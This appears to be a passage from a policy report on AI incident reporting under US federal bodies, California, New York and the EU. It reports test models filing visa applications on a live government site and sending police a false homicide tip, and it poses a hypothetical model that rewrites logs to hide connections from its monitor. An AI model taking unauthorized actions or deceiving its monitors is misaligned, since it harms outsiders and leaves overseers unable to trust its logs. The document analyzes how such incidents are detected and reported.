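The lapses seem to have done less damage than many people feared. When Congress revived the law in November 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials and executives worried that companies afraid of lawsuits were telling the government less. But Computer Weekly judged that the effect on sharing had been limited, and Daniel said in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change". He runs an organization that shares threat data and he favors renewal, so he had good reason to report a collapse if he had seen one.

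He did suspect that the law's uncertain status had discouraged new organizations from starting to share, or existing ones from sharing more. His own members already have agreements and habits that can survive six weeks without legal protection. A utility that has never shared anything has neither, and nobody will notice if it decides not to start. The lapses are therefore decent evidence that an established network can survive a short gap in legal protection, but weak evidence about AI incident sharing, where most potential participants would be new.

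Even a popular law can expire if one committee chair can hold up its renewal. Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the information-sharing law itself, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, will not accept a long renewal without a ban on federal officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Senator Gary Peters, who has sponsored ten-year extensions, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency with the same initials. The administration also supports a long-term renewal (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump admin will push for 'long-term' reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law*, 2026). In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to keep a provision in the House's defense bill that would extend the law through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could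 suffer without new legal protections*, 2026).

Even a permanent version of the law would cover only some AI incidents. The law protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Daniel thinks its definitions arguably already cover much of what defenders need for AI, but he wants Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. Neither the current definitions nor the expanded ones would obviously help the vendor of the water agent, whose product failed without an attacker. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told GAO that uncertainty about liability is a major reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools.

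### The reporting duty that has not begun

Congress passed a second law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, in March 2022. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. More than four and a half years later, operators still don't have to comply, because CISA has not issued the final rule that would settle the details and put the requirement into effect.

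CISA published a draft of its cyber reporting rule in April 2024. According to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), it then missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and a target of May 2026, and set another for September. The White House has been reviewing the rule since October 1. Staff losses may explain part of the delay, but not all of it. CISA also had to make difficult choices about the rule's scope, because it would cover about 316,000 organizations by one estimate, and some of them already report to other agencies. And the final review depends on the White House, not on CISA's staffing.

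In the meantime, reporting by infrastructure operators remains voluntary. CISA updated its online form in November 2026 so that analysts can more easily tell when attacks on different organizations belong to one campaign. The form takes about 30 minutes to prepare and complete, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). Congress could have used a form like this as a fallback by requiring operators to fill it in from a fixed date if the rule was late. A reporting duty can start faster, as it did in New York, which requires local governments and public authorities to report on the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines. In May 2026, New York's system was less than 18 months old and had already received 202 reports, though it had far fewer organizations to cover.

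Once the federal rule takes effect, CISA will need staff to read the incident reports. If one in 50 covered organizations had a reportable incident each year, CISA would receive more than 6,000 reports, or about 120 a week. With too few analysts, it could build up a backlog like the NVD's.

### Evidence of weaker service

Most of the evidence that CISA now does less comes from people who deal with it. Daniel told Roll Call that it was sending fewer alerts because of lower "staffing and dollars". Ahern testified that CISA had become less available to New York's state agencies and local governments, and that CISA and DHS's intelligence office were sending less threat intelligence, of lower quality, and giving fewer classified briefings. An industry source told Axios in 2026 that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to contact with threat information. Staff cuts can therefore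 reduce the information CISA receives even if its reporting form still works.

States can also lose trust in CISA. After hackers defaced a website for election candidates in June 2025, the office of Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, did not call CISA. Fontes, a Democrat, said that the administration had politicized and weakened the agency.

These witnesses have interests of their own. Ahern was asking Congress for money, and he works for a Democratic governor. At the same hearing, Florida's chief information officer, who works for a Republican governor, called the federal government an essential partner and listed CISA first among the sources of his state's threat intelligence. CISA has continued some of its work. Before the 2026 midterm elections it offered free vulnerability scanning and activated a group to share information about threats. In June 2026 it ordered federal civilian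 agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. That order makes NIST's delays more serious, because an analysis that arrives on the third day may now come too late.

The cuts have also made their own effects harder to measure. Ahern said that the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a free annual survey in which localities assessed their own defenses, had been discontinued. Darby testified that Tennessee organizations that took part three years in a row had improved their scores by 19.2%. Self-assessment is a rough measure, but the survey covered small towns that few others reach, and it would have shown whether their progress continued after 2025.

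Nobody has publicly shown that the cuts caused a particular breach. *America Exposed*, a 2025 report from the advocacy group Issue One, argues that they endangered the country and that the consequences are "already visible" in attacks on pipelines, hospitals and election systems. But attackers hit such targets before 2025 too, and two of the report's three case studies date from 2021 and 2022. To blame the cuts for a breach, an investigator would have to show that CISA would otherwise have warned the victim in time and that the victim would have acted on the warning. The Cyber Safety Review Board could have investigated this. Walkinshaw's letter concedes that "little is known" about the effects, which is why its signers asked GAO to study them.

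Attack counts alone would not show the effect of CISA's shrinking either. New York's local response team handled 157 incidents in roughly the first four months of 2026, up from 145 in all of 2025, but part of the increase reflects the new duty to report. Ransomware incidents reported to the state fell from 14 in 2023 to none in the first four months of 2026, while CISA was shrinking. Ahern attributes the drop to the security tools that New York provides to its local governments.

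### The case for a smaller agency

The administration and its allies argue that CISA strayed from its purpose. Republicans have complained for years that its efforts against online disinformation singled out conservatives and infringed on free speech. The White House's 2026 budget proposal would have closed the offices that did this work and those that dealt with outside groups, leaving CISA to concentrate on federal networks and threats to critical infrastructure. Chris Cummiskey, a DHS official under President Obama, told Axios that the request put "a lot of energy" into the agency's core programs. Some experts also doubted that CISA had done much to secure critical infrastructure even before the cuts. A CISA spokeswoman said in 2025 that the agency remained "laser-focused" on critical infrastructure and continued to strengthen its partnerships and provide threat intelligence.

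A government can reasonably decide that a security agency should not police online speech, and that would justify closing a few offices. It doesn't explain why CISA should send fewer alerts or lose staff from the regional offices that help with incidents. Mullin's stronger argument is that CISA can manage with 2,800 people if states do more and the savings go to state and local governments. New York's ransomware figures suggest that a state can do a great deal with enough money. But as of June 2026 the administration had not proposed moving any of CISA's former funding to the states, according to CyberScoop. Andrew Grotto, who worked on cyber policy in the White House under Obama and in Trump's first term, called it "a fool's errand" to expect a rural water utility to take on China's Ministry of State Security.

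## The new US federal channel for reporting AI incidents

In October 2026 the White House asked a defense official to design a process for reporting AI incidents, although CISA already collects reports of cyberattacks and could have taken AI incident reports as well. At the end of November there was still no rule, but the White House had told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three agencies, including CISA, had published guidance on how to handle and report them.

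### From the Action Plan to a task force

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration called for planning to minimize disruption to critical services when AI systems fail. It wanted government and industry to add AI to their existing incident response practices, and it put NIST, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in charge of the technical work. According to Raunak and Cihon, NIST was to work with AI and cybersecurity companies on standards, best practices and equipment, such as the "fly-away kits" that response teams take to the scene. That work would help teams that already knew about an incident, but it didn't give anyone a place to report one.

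NIST held a workshop on AI incident management on May 14, 2026. The speakers included specialists from CrowdStrike, Amazon Web Services and Google, as well as the director of the AI Incident Database. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on November 2, more than 400 people took part, and the work still to do includes sharing information about incidents, collecting evidence, and settling what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

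NIST may also be short of people for this work. Harold Booth, who told a conference in April that NIST could not keep up with the NVD, chaired one of the workshop's sessions. Chairing one session is a small burden, but it suggests that the AI incident project draws on some of the same experts as the NVD.

The White House moved faster. On October 4, a week after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Federal agencies have adopted it, and the center at NIST is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,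 leads the task force and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump wrote that it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure organizations and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA was not visibly involved in that role.

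Within a week, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had taken actions nobody asked for, including filing visa applications. That incident prompted the task force's first "action", a declaration that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Clayton said the members had also set up three subcommittees, on working with infrastructure operators, on incident reporting and response, and on law enforcement, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026).

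### Twenty visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer writes that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, along with several other unintended actions.

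In July, a model also sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

| | Visa applications | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | May and August 2026 | July 2026 |
| When Anthropic detected it | Hoefer gives no date | Late September |
| When Anthropic told those affected | Hoefer gives no date | Early October |
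| When it became public | By October 9 | By October 9 |
| Time from event to publication | About 19 to 23 weeks for the May filings, 6 to 10 for those in August | About 10 to 14 weeks |

The ranges are wide because most of the dates give only the month. For the police tip, if "late September" means after September 20, Anthropic took between 52 and 91 days to detect the tip and at most 18 more to tell the police, so detection took up roughly three-quarters of the delay or more. The police complained of a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the incident, which is consistent with these dates if the model sent the tip near the end of July.

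The White House's demand for immediate disclosure would have made little difference here, because a developer can disclose only what it has noticed. If Anthropic had called the police within an hour of detecting the tip, the police would still have heard at least seven weeks late. They also could not easily have reported the problem themselves, because a false tip from a model may look just like a false tip from a person.

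The visa dates suggest the same weakness. At least two months passed between the May filings and the August ones, so Anthropic either had not noticed the first batch or had not fixed its cause before the model filed the second. A reporting rule could deal with this by also setting a deadline for reviewing the logs of any test that can reach the internet.

Neither episode shows how often Anthropic's models do such things. Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) cautions that individual reports do not establish how often a model fails. Twenty filings would be alarming if they came from a hundred tests but might be a curiosity if they came from a million, so a useful incident form would include the number of tests as well as the number of failures.

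### What counts as a control incident

On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary guidance for developers. The agencies had probably started writing it before the disclosures, which came only a week before publication. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), it is the most detailed federal cybersecurity guidance for the isolated environments in which developers test models.

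*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as a significant, "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaches the stated or implied limits on its task, or the safeguards that keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the organization running the agent nor an attacker directed it. An action can qualify even if it affects no one outside that organization. A control near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

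These definitions are based on control, whereas most others are based on harm. The visa applications seem to have hurt nobody, so a register of harms might have classed them as a near miss or left them out. Under the guidance, they appear to count as a full control incident because the model left the practice environment and entered a live government process. The police tip also counts, since the agencies list unauthorized communication with outsiders as an example.

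The water agent is a harder case. Nobody told it to order several times the normal dose of chlorine, but it was doing its assigned job after misreading a sensor and did not bypass any restriction, so the forty illnesses might not count as a control incident. A utility could argue that the dose broke an implicit policy, and the agencies do mention agents that manipulate physical equipment in unauthorized ways. In May, Raunak and Cihon listed operational failures in critical infrastructure as a type of malfunction, which fits the case better. But the October guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

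The definition also excludes actions that an attacker caused. If an agent obeys instructions that someone hid in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. The distinction makes sense for an investigator, because the two failures need different fixes. It is less helpful on the first day, when the developer may not know whether the agent acted by itself or followed a hidden command. Hoefer says the task force is looking at a broader range of incidents, including hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user gets around a model's restrictions. If Michael's process covers all of these, a developer could report an incident first and classify it later.

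Even the agencies have described control incidents inconsistently. In a press release four days after the guidance, NSA (2026) described them as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". An agent that broke out of its restrictions during a test but affected nothing outside the company would meet the joint definition but perhaps not this one. The NSA also urged all organizations that use AI to adopt the practices, though the guidance is mainly written for a much smaller group.

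NIST, NSA and CISA also tell developers to set their own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring among the areas for future work. Until there is a shared scale, one developer may call an event serious that another would call minor, and government analysts will have trouble comparing their reports.

### Evidence, recovery and where reports go

The last six of the guidance's ten practices cover what a developer does after detecting unwanted activity. The developer collects and analyzes the evidence, shuts down the activity, and checks and strengthens containment before letting the agent run again. It then coordinates with those affected, notifies the government and shares information publicly.

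Hoefer says developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. The logs need protection partly because a capable agent with system access might be able to change them. For the visa incident, a good record would show what the model did when the practice form failed to load, which instructions it had at the time, and whether any monitoring system flagged the submission.

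A report can do the most good quickly at the recovery step. If Anthropic had detected the May filings and followed this practice, it would have confirmed, before rerunning the test, that the model could no longer reach the live form, and the August filings would probably not have happened. But the practice is voluntary and lets the developer decide when containment is strong enough. An outside reviewer would make that decision more credible but would also slow down a company that wants to keep testing.

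Reports of incidents and near misses can go to NIST, the NSA or CISA. This redundancy is useful because the three agencies belong to different departments. During the 76-day shutdown of DHS, CISA's parent department, a developer could still have reached NIST or the NSA. But each agency might assume another is handling a report, or two might analyze it separately, as NIST and CISA did with software flaws. The agencies could avoid both problems by giving every report one shared number and naming a lead agency for each case.

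It is less clear who will read the reports. The task force has a subcommittee for incident reporting and response, and NIST has an email address for questions about its incident work, but neither amounts to a staff assigned to receive reports. When the members met again on November 12, Michael discussed progress on national reporting standards. As of November 30, Campus Technology still found no rule specifying who must report, what triggers a report or when it is due. A few analysts could probably handle serious incidents from the small number of companies that train the most capable models. They would probably struggle to keep up with near misses, especially if developers used AI to find these in their logs.

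### Why CISA is missing from the task force

CISA helped write the guidance but has no visible role in the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that public discussions of the group had left CISA out, and that experts thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. There seems to be no official explanation for CISA's absence.

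The most likely explanation is that writing guidance requires technical expertise, while a seat on a White House task force depends more on political influence. CISA still employs people who know how to write it, despite its staff losses, but the agency had very little influence in early October. Trump announced the task force ten days after Andersen's legal term as acting director ran out and five weeks before nominating a permanent director. A confirmed director with a good relationship with the president might have asked for a seat.

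Rivalry between departments may also have contributed. In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government declare AI a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, argued that CISA has the right legal mission, manages eight other sectors and is used to problems that span industries. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicted a turf war over any attempt to name a lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The Commerce and Treasury departments had already taken a more prominent role under Trump.

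CISA's absence matters most when an incident spreads beyond the developer. Suppose the developer behind the water agent reports its faulty update to Michael's office. Somebody then has to warn hundreds of small utilities, most of which have never dealt with the Pentagon's research office. CISA has regional staff, sector contacts and an established practice of warning these utilities, though all three are weaker than they were. The task force's infrastructure subcommittee would have to build its own network or ask for CISA's help during the emergency.

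The new channel could also duplicate CISA's existing form. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on CISA's update to that form. Two days later, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. A bank hit by such an attack might eventually have to report it to both CISA and the task force, even though CISA's form could probably serve both with an extra question about AI.

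### How long the channel would last

The parts of the new channel have different foundations, and most of them are weak.

| Part | What it rests on | What could end or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's work on AI incidents | The Action Plan, a White House policy document | A new plan, or other demands on NIST's staff |
| The ten practices | Voluntary guidance from three agencies | Developers ignoring it, or an agency withdrawing |
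| The task force | The president's decision and a charter | The president dissolving it or losing interest |
| The reporting process | An assignment to Emil Michael | Michael leaving before he finishes it |
| Legal protection for sharing cyber threat information | The 2015 law | Its expiry on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it |

The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The president can end it without asking Congress, much as DHS dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board mid-investigation. If he did, the guidance would still be on NIST's website and developers could still write to the three agencies, but they would be under less pressure to do so, and Michael's unfinished process might have no successor.

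That process depends heavily on one person. Michael has the support of a large department, which CISA's vulnerability chief lacked when she represented her agency on the CVE board. But his main job is defense research, and another official might not want to inherit a reporting system for civilian companies. The White House could reduce this risk by naming a permanent agency to take over the process as soon as he designs it.

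It would also help if the government published a monthly count of reports, incidents and near misses. The guidance asks developers to share information publicly, which leaves each company to choose what to reveal. The government may be inclined to keep what it receives secret, since the director of national intelligence is the chair and the NSA is among the recipients. There are good reasons to withhold details that would help someone misuse a model, but a monthly count would reveal very little. Outsiders could tell from a sudden drop that developers had stopped reporting or that nobody was processing their reports.

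### The case for speed and its limits

The best argument for a White House channel is that it can start quickly. The task force had an official in charge of reporting 11 days after a presidential announcement, whereas CISA still has no final cyber reporting rule more than four and a half years after Congress ordered one. A White House group can also get several departments to act on the same report, which would be valuable in a case such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. A developer in that position needs to reach someone who can warn other companies the same day, even if the reporting forms are not yet final.

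The federal channel was set up quickly and is so far more a demand for reports than a system. Anthropic reported its incidents before the task force told anyone to, and OpenAI had already published a framework on September 16 for disclosing misaligned behavior by its models. According to Campus Technology, OpenAI's framework covers unauthorized actions and failures that cast doubt on the company's published safety claims, even when they cause no harm. Both companies may disclose many incidents whatever the White House does. A federal channel adds most when it brings in reports that companies would prefer to keep quiet, but a demand without a clear duty or legal protection is likely to be least effective in those cases.

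Hoefer explains why candor is risky for companies. A good report includes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and these details would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. Investors would read it too, and Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in late October. The task force has not made candor easier. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force also has a law enforcement subcommittee alongside the one for incident reports, and a company's lawyers would want to know whether the two share files.

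At the November meeting, members discussed letting infrastructure operators report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. The White House could tell federal agencies not to use such reports for enforcement, but it could not stop a customer from suing or a state from prosecuting. Only a statute could do much to limit those risks. The 2015 law deals with cyber threats, so it may not protect a report about a model that files visa applications by itself.

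The new Congress could write a firmer reporting arrangement into law after January 2027. In testimony to two House subcommittees in early December, Nick Leiserson of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology urged them to "shore up our institutions" (Leiserson 2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). Congress could give one agency the duty to receive AI incident reports, fund its analysts and protect the companies that report. It would not have to repeal anything first, because the existing channel has no basis in statute.

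The task force's 120-day deadline, counted from its first meeting, falls around February 12, about six weeks into the new Congress, so the White House and Congress may be designing rival systems at the same time. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Even a law would not guarantee a working channel. DHS withdrew money from the MS-ISAC after Congress had appropriated it, and a department opposed to the new reporting system could withdraw its funding in the same way.

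## Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

Unlike Congress, California, New York and the European Union have made AI incident reporting a legal duty. Companies must file required reports even if the receiving office has lost half its staff, so reports are more likely to keep arriving than through the voluntary federal channel. But the laws cover a narrow range of incidents and require little of the receiving offices once a report arrives.

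### Who must report, and to whom

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York's RAISE Act, finalized by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), both require frontier developers to report incidents. Frontier developers are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only large frontier developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, can be fined under these laws for failing to report. The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk and require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

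The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. One applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a water supply. The other applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

| | California | New York | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU: high-risk systems |
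|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers |
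| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Authorities must protect confidential information | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by member states |
| Public summary | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 | No equivalent | No equivalent |

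Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues recount that an earlier version defined incidents by reference to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition.

In Europe, a 2026 amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. They now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The article on incident reports is in a different chapter of the act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect until those rules start. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power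 Jurisdictions* (2026), under the amendment a defined class of providers now reports directly to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, with the same deadlines as before.

The postponement did not affect general-purpose models. Their providers can sign a Code of Practice that requires them to manage systemic risks, partly by reporting incidents (*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, 2026). Under the code, "without undue delay" means within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident.

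### What counts as reportable

In California and New York, a critical safety incident is any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to elicit such deception do not count.

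A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

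Only the fourth kind of incident must be reported even if it causes no harm. If a spy stole the weights of a leading model, neither California nor New York would require a report unless someone was hurt.

Every part of the EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI system must directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death qualifies, even if it is unrelated to a possible catastrophe. Providers of high-risk systems must report a disruption of infrastructure within two days, a death within 10 days and any other serious incident within 15 days.

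### A model that hides from its monitors

Suppose a frontier developer has one of its models work overnight on the company's own software, while a separate program watches for unusual network connections. The model makes several such connections, then rewrites the log so that they look like routine backups. An engineer discovers the change a week later. The model sent nothing outside the company and harmed nobody.

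California and New York would both treat rewriting the log as a deceptive technique, and the exception for tests doesn't apply because the model was doing ordinary work. The developer must therefore report the episode to both states if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither law specifies how to measure that increase, and the developer makes the first judgment. If it decides that the episode didn't meet this condition, it need not tell anyone. In the EU it would not have to report in either case, because none of the listed harms occurred.

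Small changes to the facts give very different results.

| Event | Reportable in California and New York? | Reportable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A model rewrites a log during ordinary work | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke deception | No | No |
| An outsider steals a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | No | Yes, within five days under the Code of Practice |
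| A model files 20 visa applications on a live government website | Probably not | Probably not |
| The water agent's overdose makes forty people ill | Unclear | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |

Anthropic's model filed the visa applications without permission, but it does not appear to have deceived Anthropic, and nobody was injured. The false homicide tip misled the police rather than the developer. So the incidents that led the White House to demand immediate disclosure were probably not reportable under any of the three laws.

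The forty illnesses fall short of the 50 in the states' definition of catastrophic risk. They would still qualify if the overdose was a "loss of control", which neither state defines. The developer could argue that the agent was under control and did its assigned job badly. The vendor that sold the agent would have no duty in either state, because it did not train the model. In the EU, the vendor would have to report, since software that controls a water supply can count as a high-risk system.

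The state laws therefore suit rare warning signs from the most powerful models, while the EU's rules for high-risk systems suit everyday harm. None of these laws would require a report about the first utility, where the operator shut off the pump in time.

### When the clock starts

Deadlines depend on what a company knows. In the log example, suppose the engineer finds the altered log at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, and a review committee formally concludes on March 12 that the alteration was a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The company might argue that it found only a strange log on March 1 and discovered the incident on March 12, which would give it until March 27. A stricter reading would count from March 1 and give it until March 16.

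That argument is harder to make in New York. In the version now in the state's code, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the company either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the log alone was enough to support that belief, the report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. The EU's data protection law also has a 72-hour deadline. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites that deadline, along with a named authority and fines for failing to report, as typical of mature reporting systems.

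Neither California nor New York sets a deadline for noticing an incident, so a company that checked its logs twice a year could take even longer to notice one than Anthropic did with the false police tip and still not miss a reporting deadline.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and New York require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police department or public health agency, within 24 hours. This route would work even if the state's AI office were overwhelmed, but it means the office may not be the first to hear about the most urgent cases.

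### Who will read the reports

No recipient of incident reports appears to have published how many staff it has assigned to handle them or how much it will spend on the work. California's Office of Emergency Services also deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and SB 53 gave it no money for its new task. A bad fire season could leave it with fewer staff for AI incidents, as a hiring freeze would.

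New York has a more secure source of money. Its new office, still unnamed when the law firm Davis Polk described the law, will charge its running costs to large frontier developers. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies paid equal shares, each would pay $500,000, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest qualifying company's revenue. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. This income is much safer than the MS-ISAC's membership fees, which a town can simply stop paying, because a developer that stopped paying would have to end its frontier model work in New York. The legislature could presumably still limit what the office spends.

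The European AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, by the Commission's count, but they also have to carry out the rest of the AI Act. The original plan divided reports on high-risk systems among national authorities, so a staff shortage in one country would have affected only that country's reports. Sending more reports to the AI Office should make it easier to spot a fault that occurs in several countries, but a staff shortage there would affect reports from all of them.

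There is also no public record yet of how many reports California has received. The California Office of Emergency Services' web page *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary as due on January 1, 2027, and shows no filing so far.

That summary may not reveal a backlog. SB 53 requires it to cover the incidents that the office has reviewed, not all those it has received. If developers sent in 40 reports and the office read ten, it would have to summarize only those ten. The office must review every report from a developer, but the law sets no deadline and lets the office ignore reports from the public. New York's law has the same gaps. Both offices could reveal any backlog at almost no cost by publishing the number of reports received next to the number reviewed.

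Neither law requires the office to warn other companies, investigate or coordinate a response. The offices may pass reports to other government bodies. For example, California may send them to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Of the seven functions, the laws secure intake and some confidentiality and leave the rest to the discretion of whoever is in charge.

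A report has some value even if nobody reads it, because the company has to decide what happened in order to write it, and an investigator could use the dated record after a worse incident. California can also learn of problems from employees. Those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can take certain serious concerns to the state's attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. The attorney general must publish a separate yearly summary of these reports. If employees regularly described incidents that were missing from the emergency office's summary, readers would have reason to suspect that companies were hiding them or that the office was not reading the reports it received.

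### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, according to the National Law Review. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and New York went ahead with its final version three months later.

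Congress could override both state laws. Under SB 53, any part of the act that federal law preempts would not apply, but the rest would stay in force. If Congress preempted the reporting duties without replacing them, American developers would have only the voluntary federal channel. New York's office might also lose its income, because its charges pay for carrying out the same law.

California and New York are weaker backups for each other than they seem. If a budget crisis hit one state, the other would still receive reports. But their laws are so similar that one act of Congress or one court ruling could disable both, which makes federal preemption a common-cause failure. The EU's rules would survive, but they would not replace the lost reports of deception that harmed nobody. The threat of preemption alone might make a state hesitate to hire analysts for a program that a court could soon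 suspend.

SB 53 also has a narrower federal exception for cases where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defense contract barred a company from disclosing how a model behaved, California might never learn of an incident involving that model. New York's law has no such exception.

### Accepting a federal standard in place of state reports

Both states' laws provide for possible federal reporting rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. It complies with California's reporting rules as long as it meets that standard, and breaks California law if it doesn't. A large developer that made this declaration could therefore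 face a state fine for not following guidance that is voluntary at the federal level.

This would spare companies from reporting the same event twice under different rules, and records might improve if all developers used one form. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA probably would not qualify yet, because the federal government has not set a deadline for reports.

California risks depending on an agency it does not control. Suppose the state accepts a federal standard in 2028 and every large developer signs up to it. Their reports go to a federal agency, and the emergency office in Sacramento moves its analysts to other work. In 2030 the federal agency loses most of its staff. The developers keep reporting, but nobody reads what they send. California must revoke its approval if the standard no longer meets the law's conditions, but those conditions cover only the standard's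 requirements and purpose. The standard could therefore still qualify even if the agency could not do its job. The state would receive no reports and could not tell whether any incidents had occurred.

If the federal government withdrew the standard itself, California would have to revoke its approval, and developers would again owe reports to the state within 15 days. But the emergency office would first have to notice the withdrawal and act on it, and then find people who knew how to read the reports.

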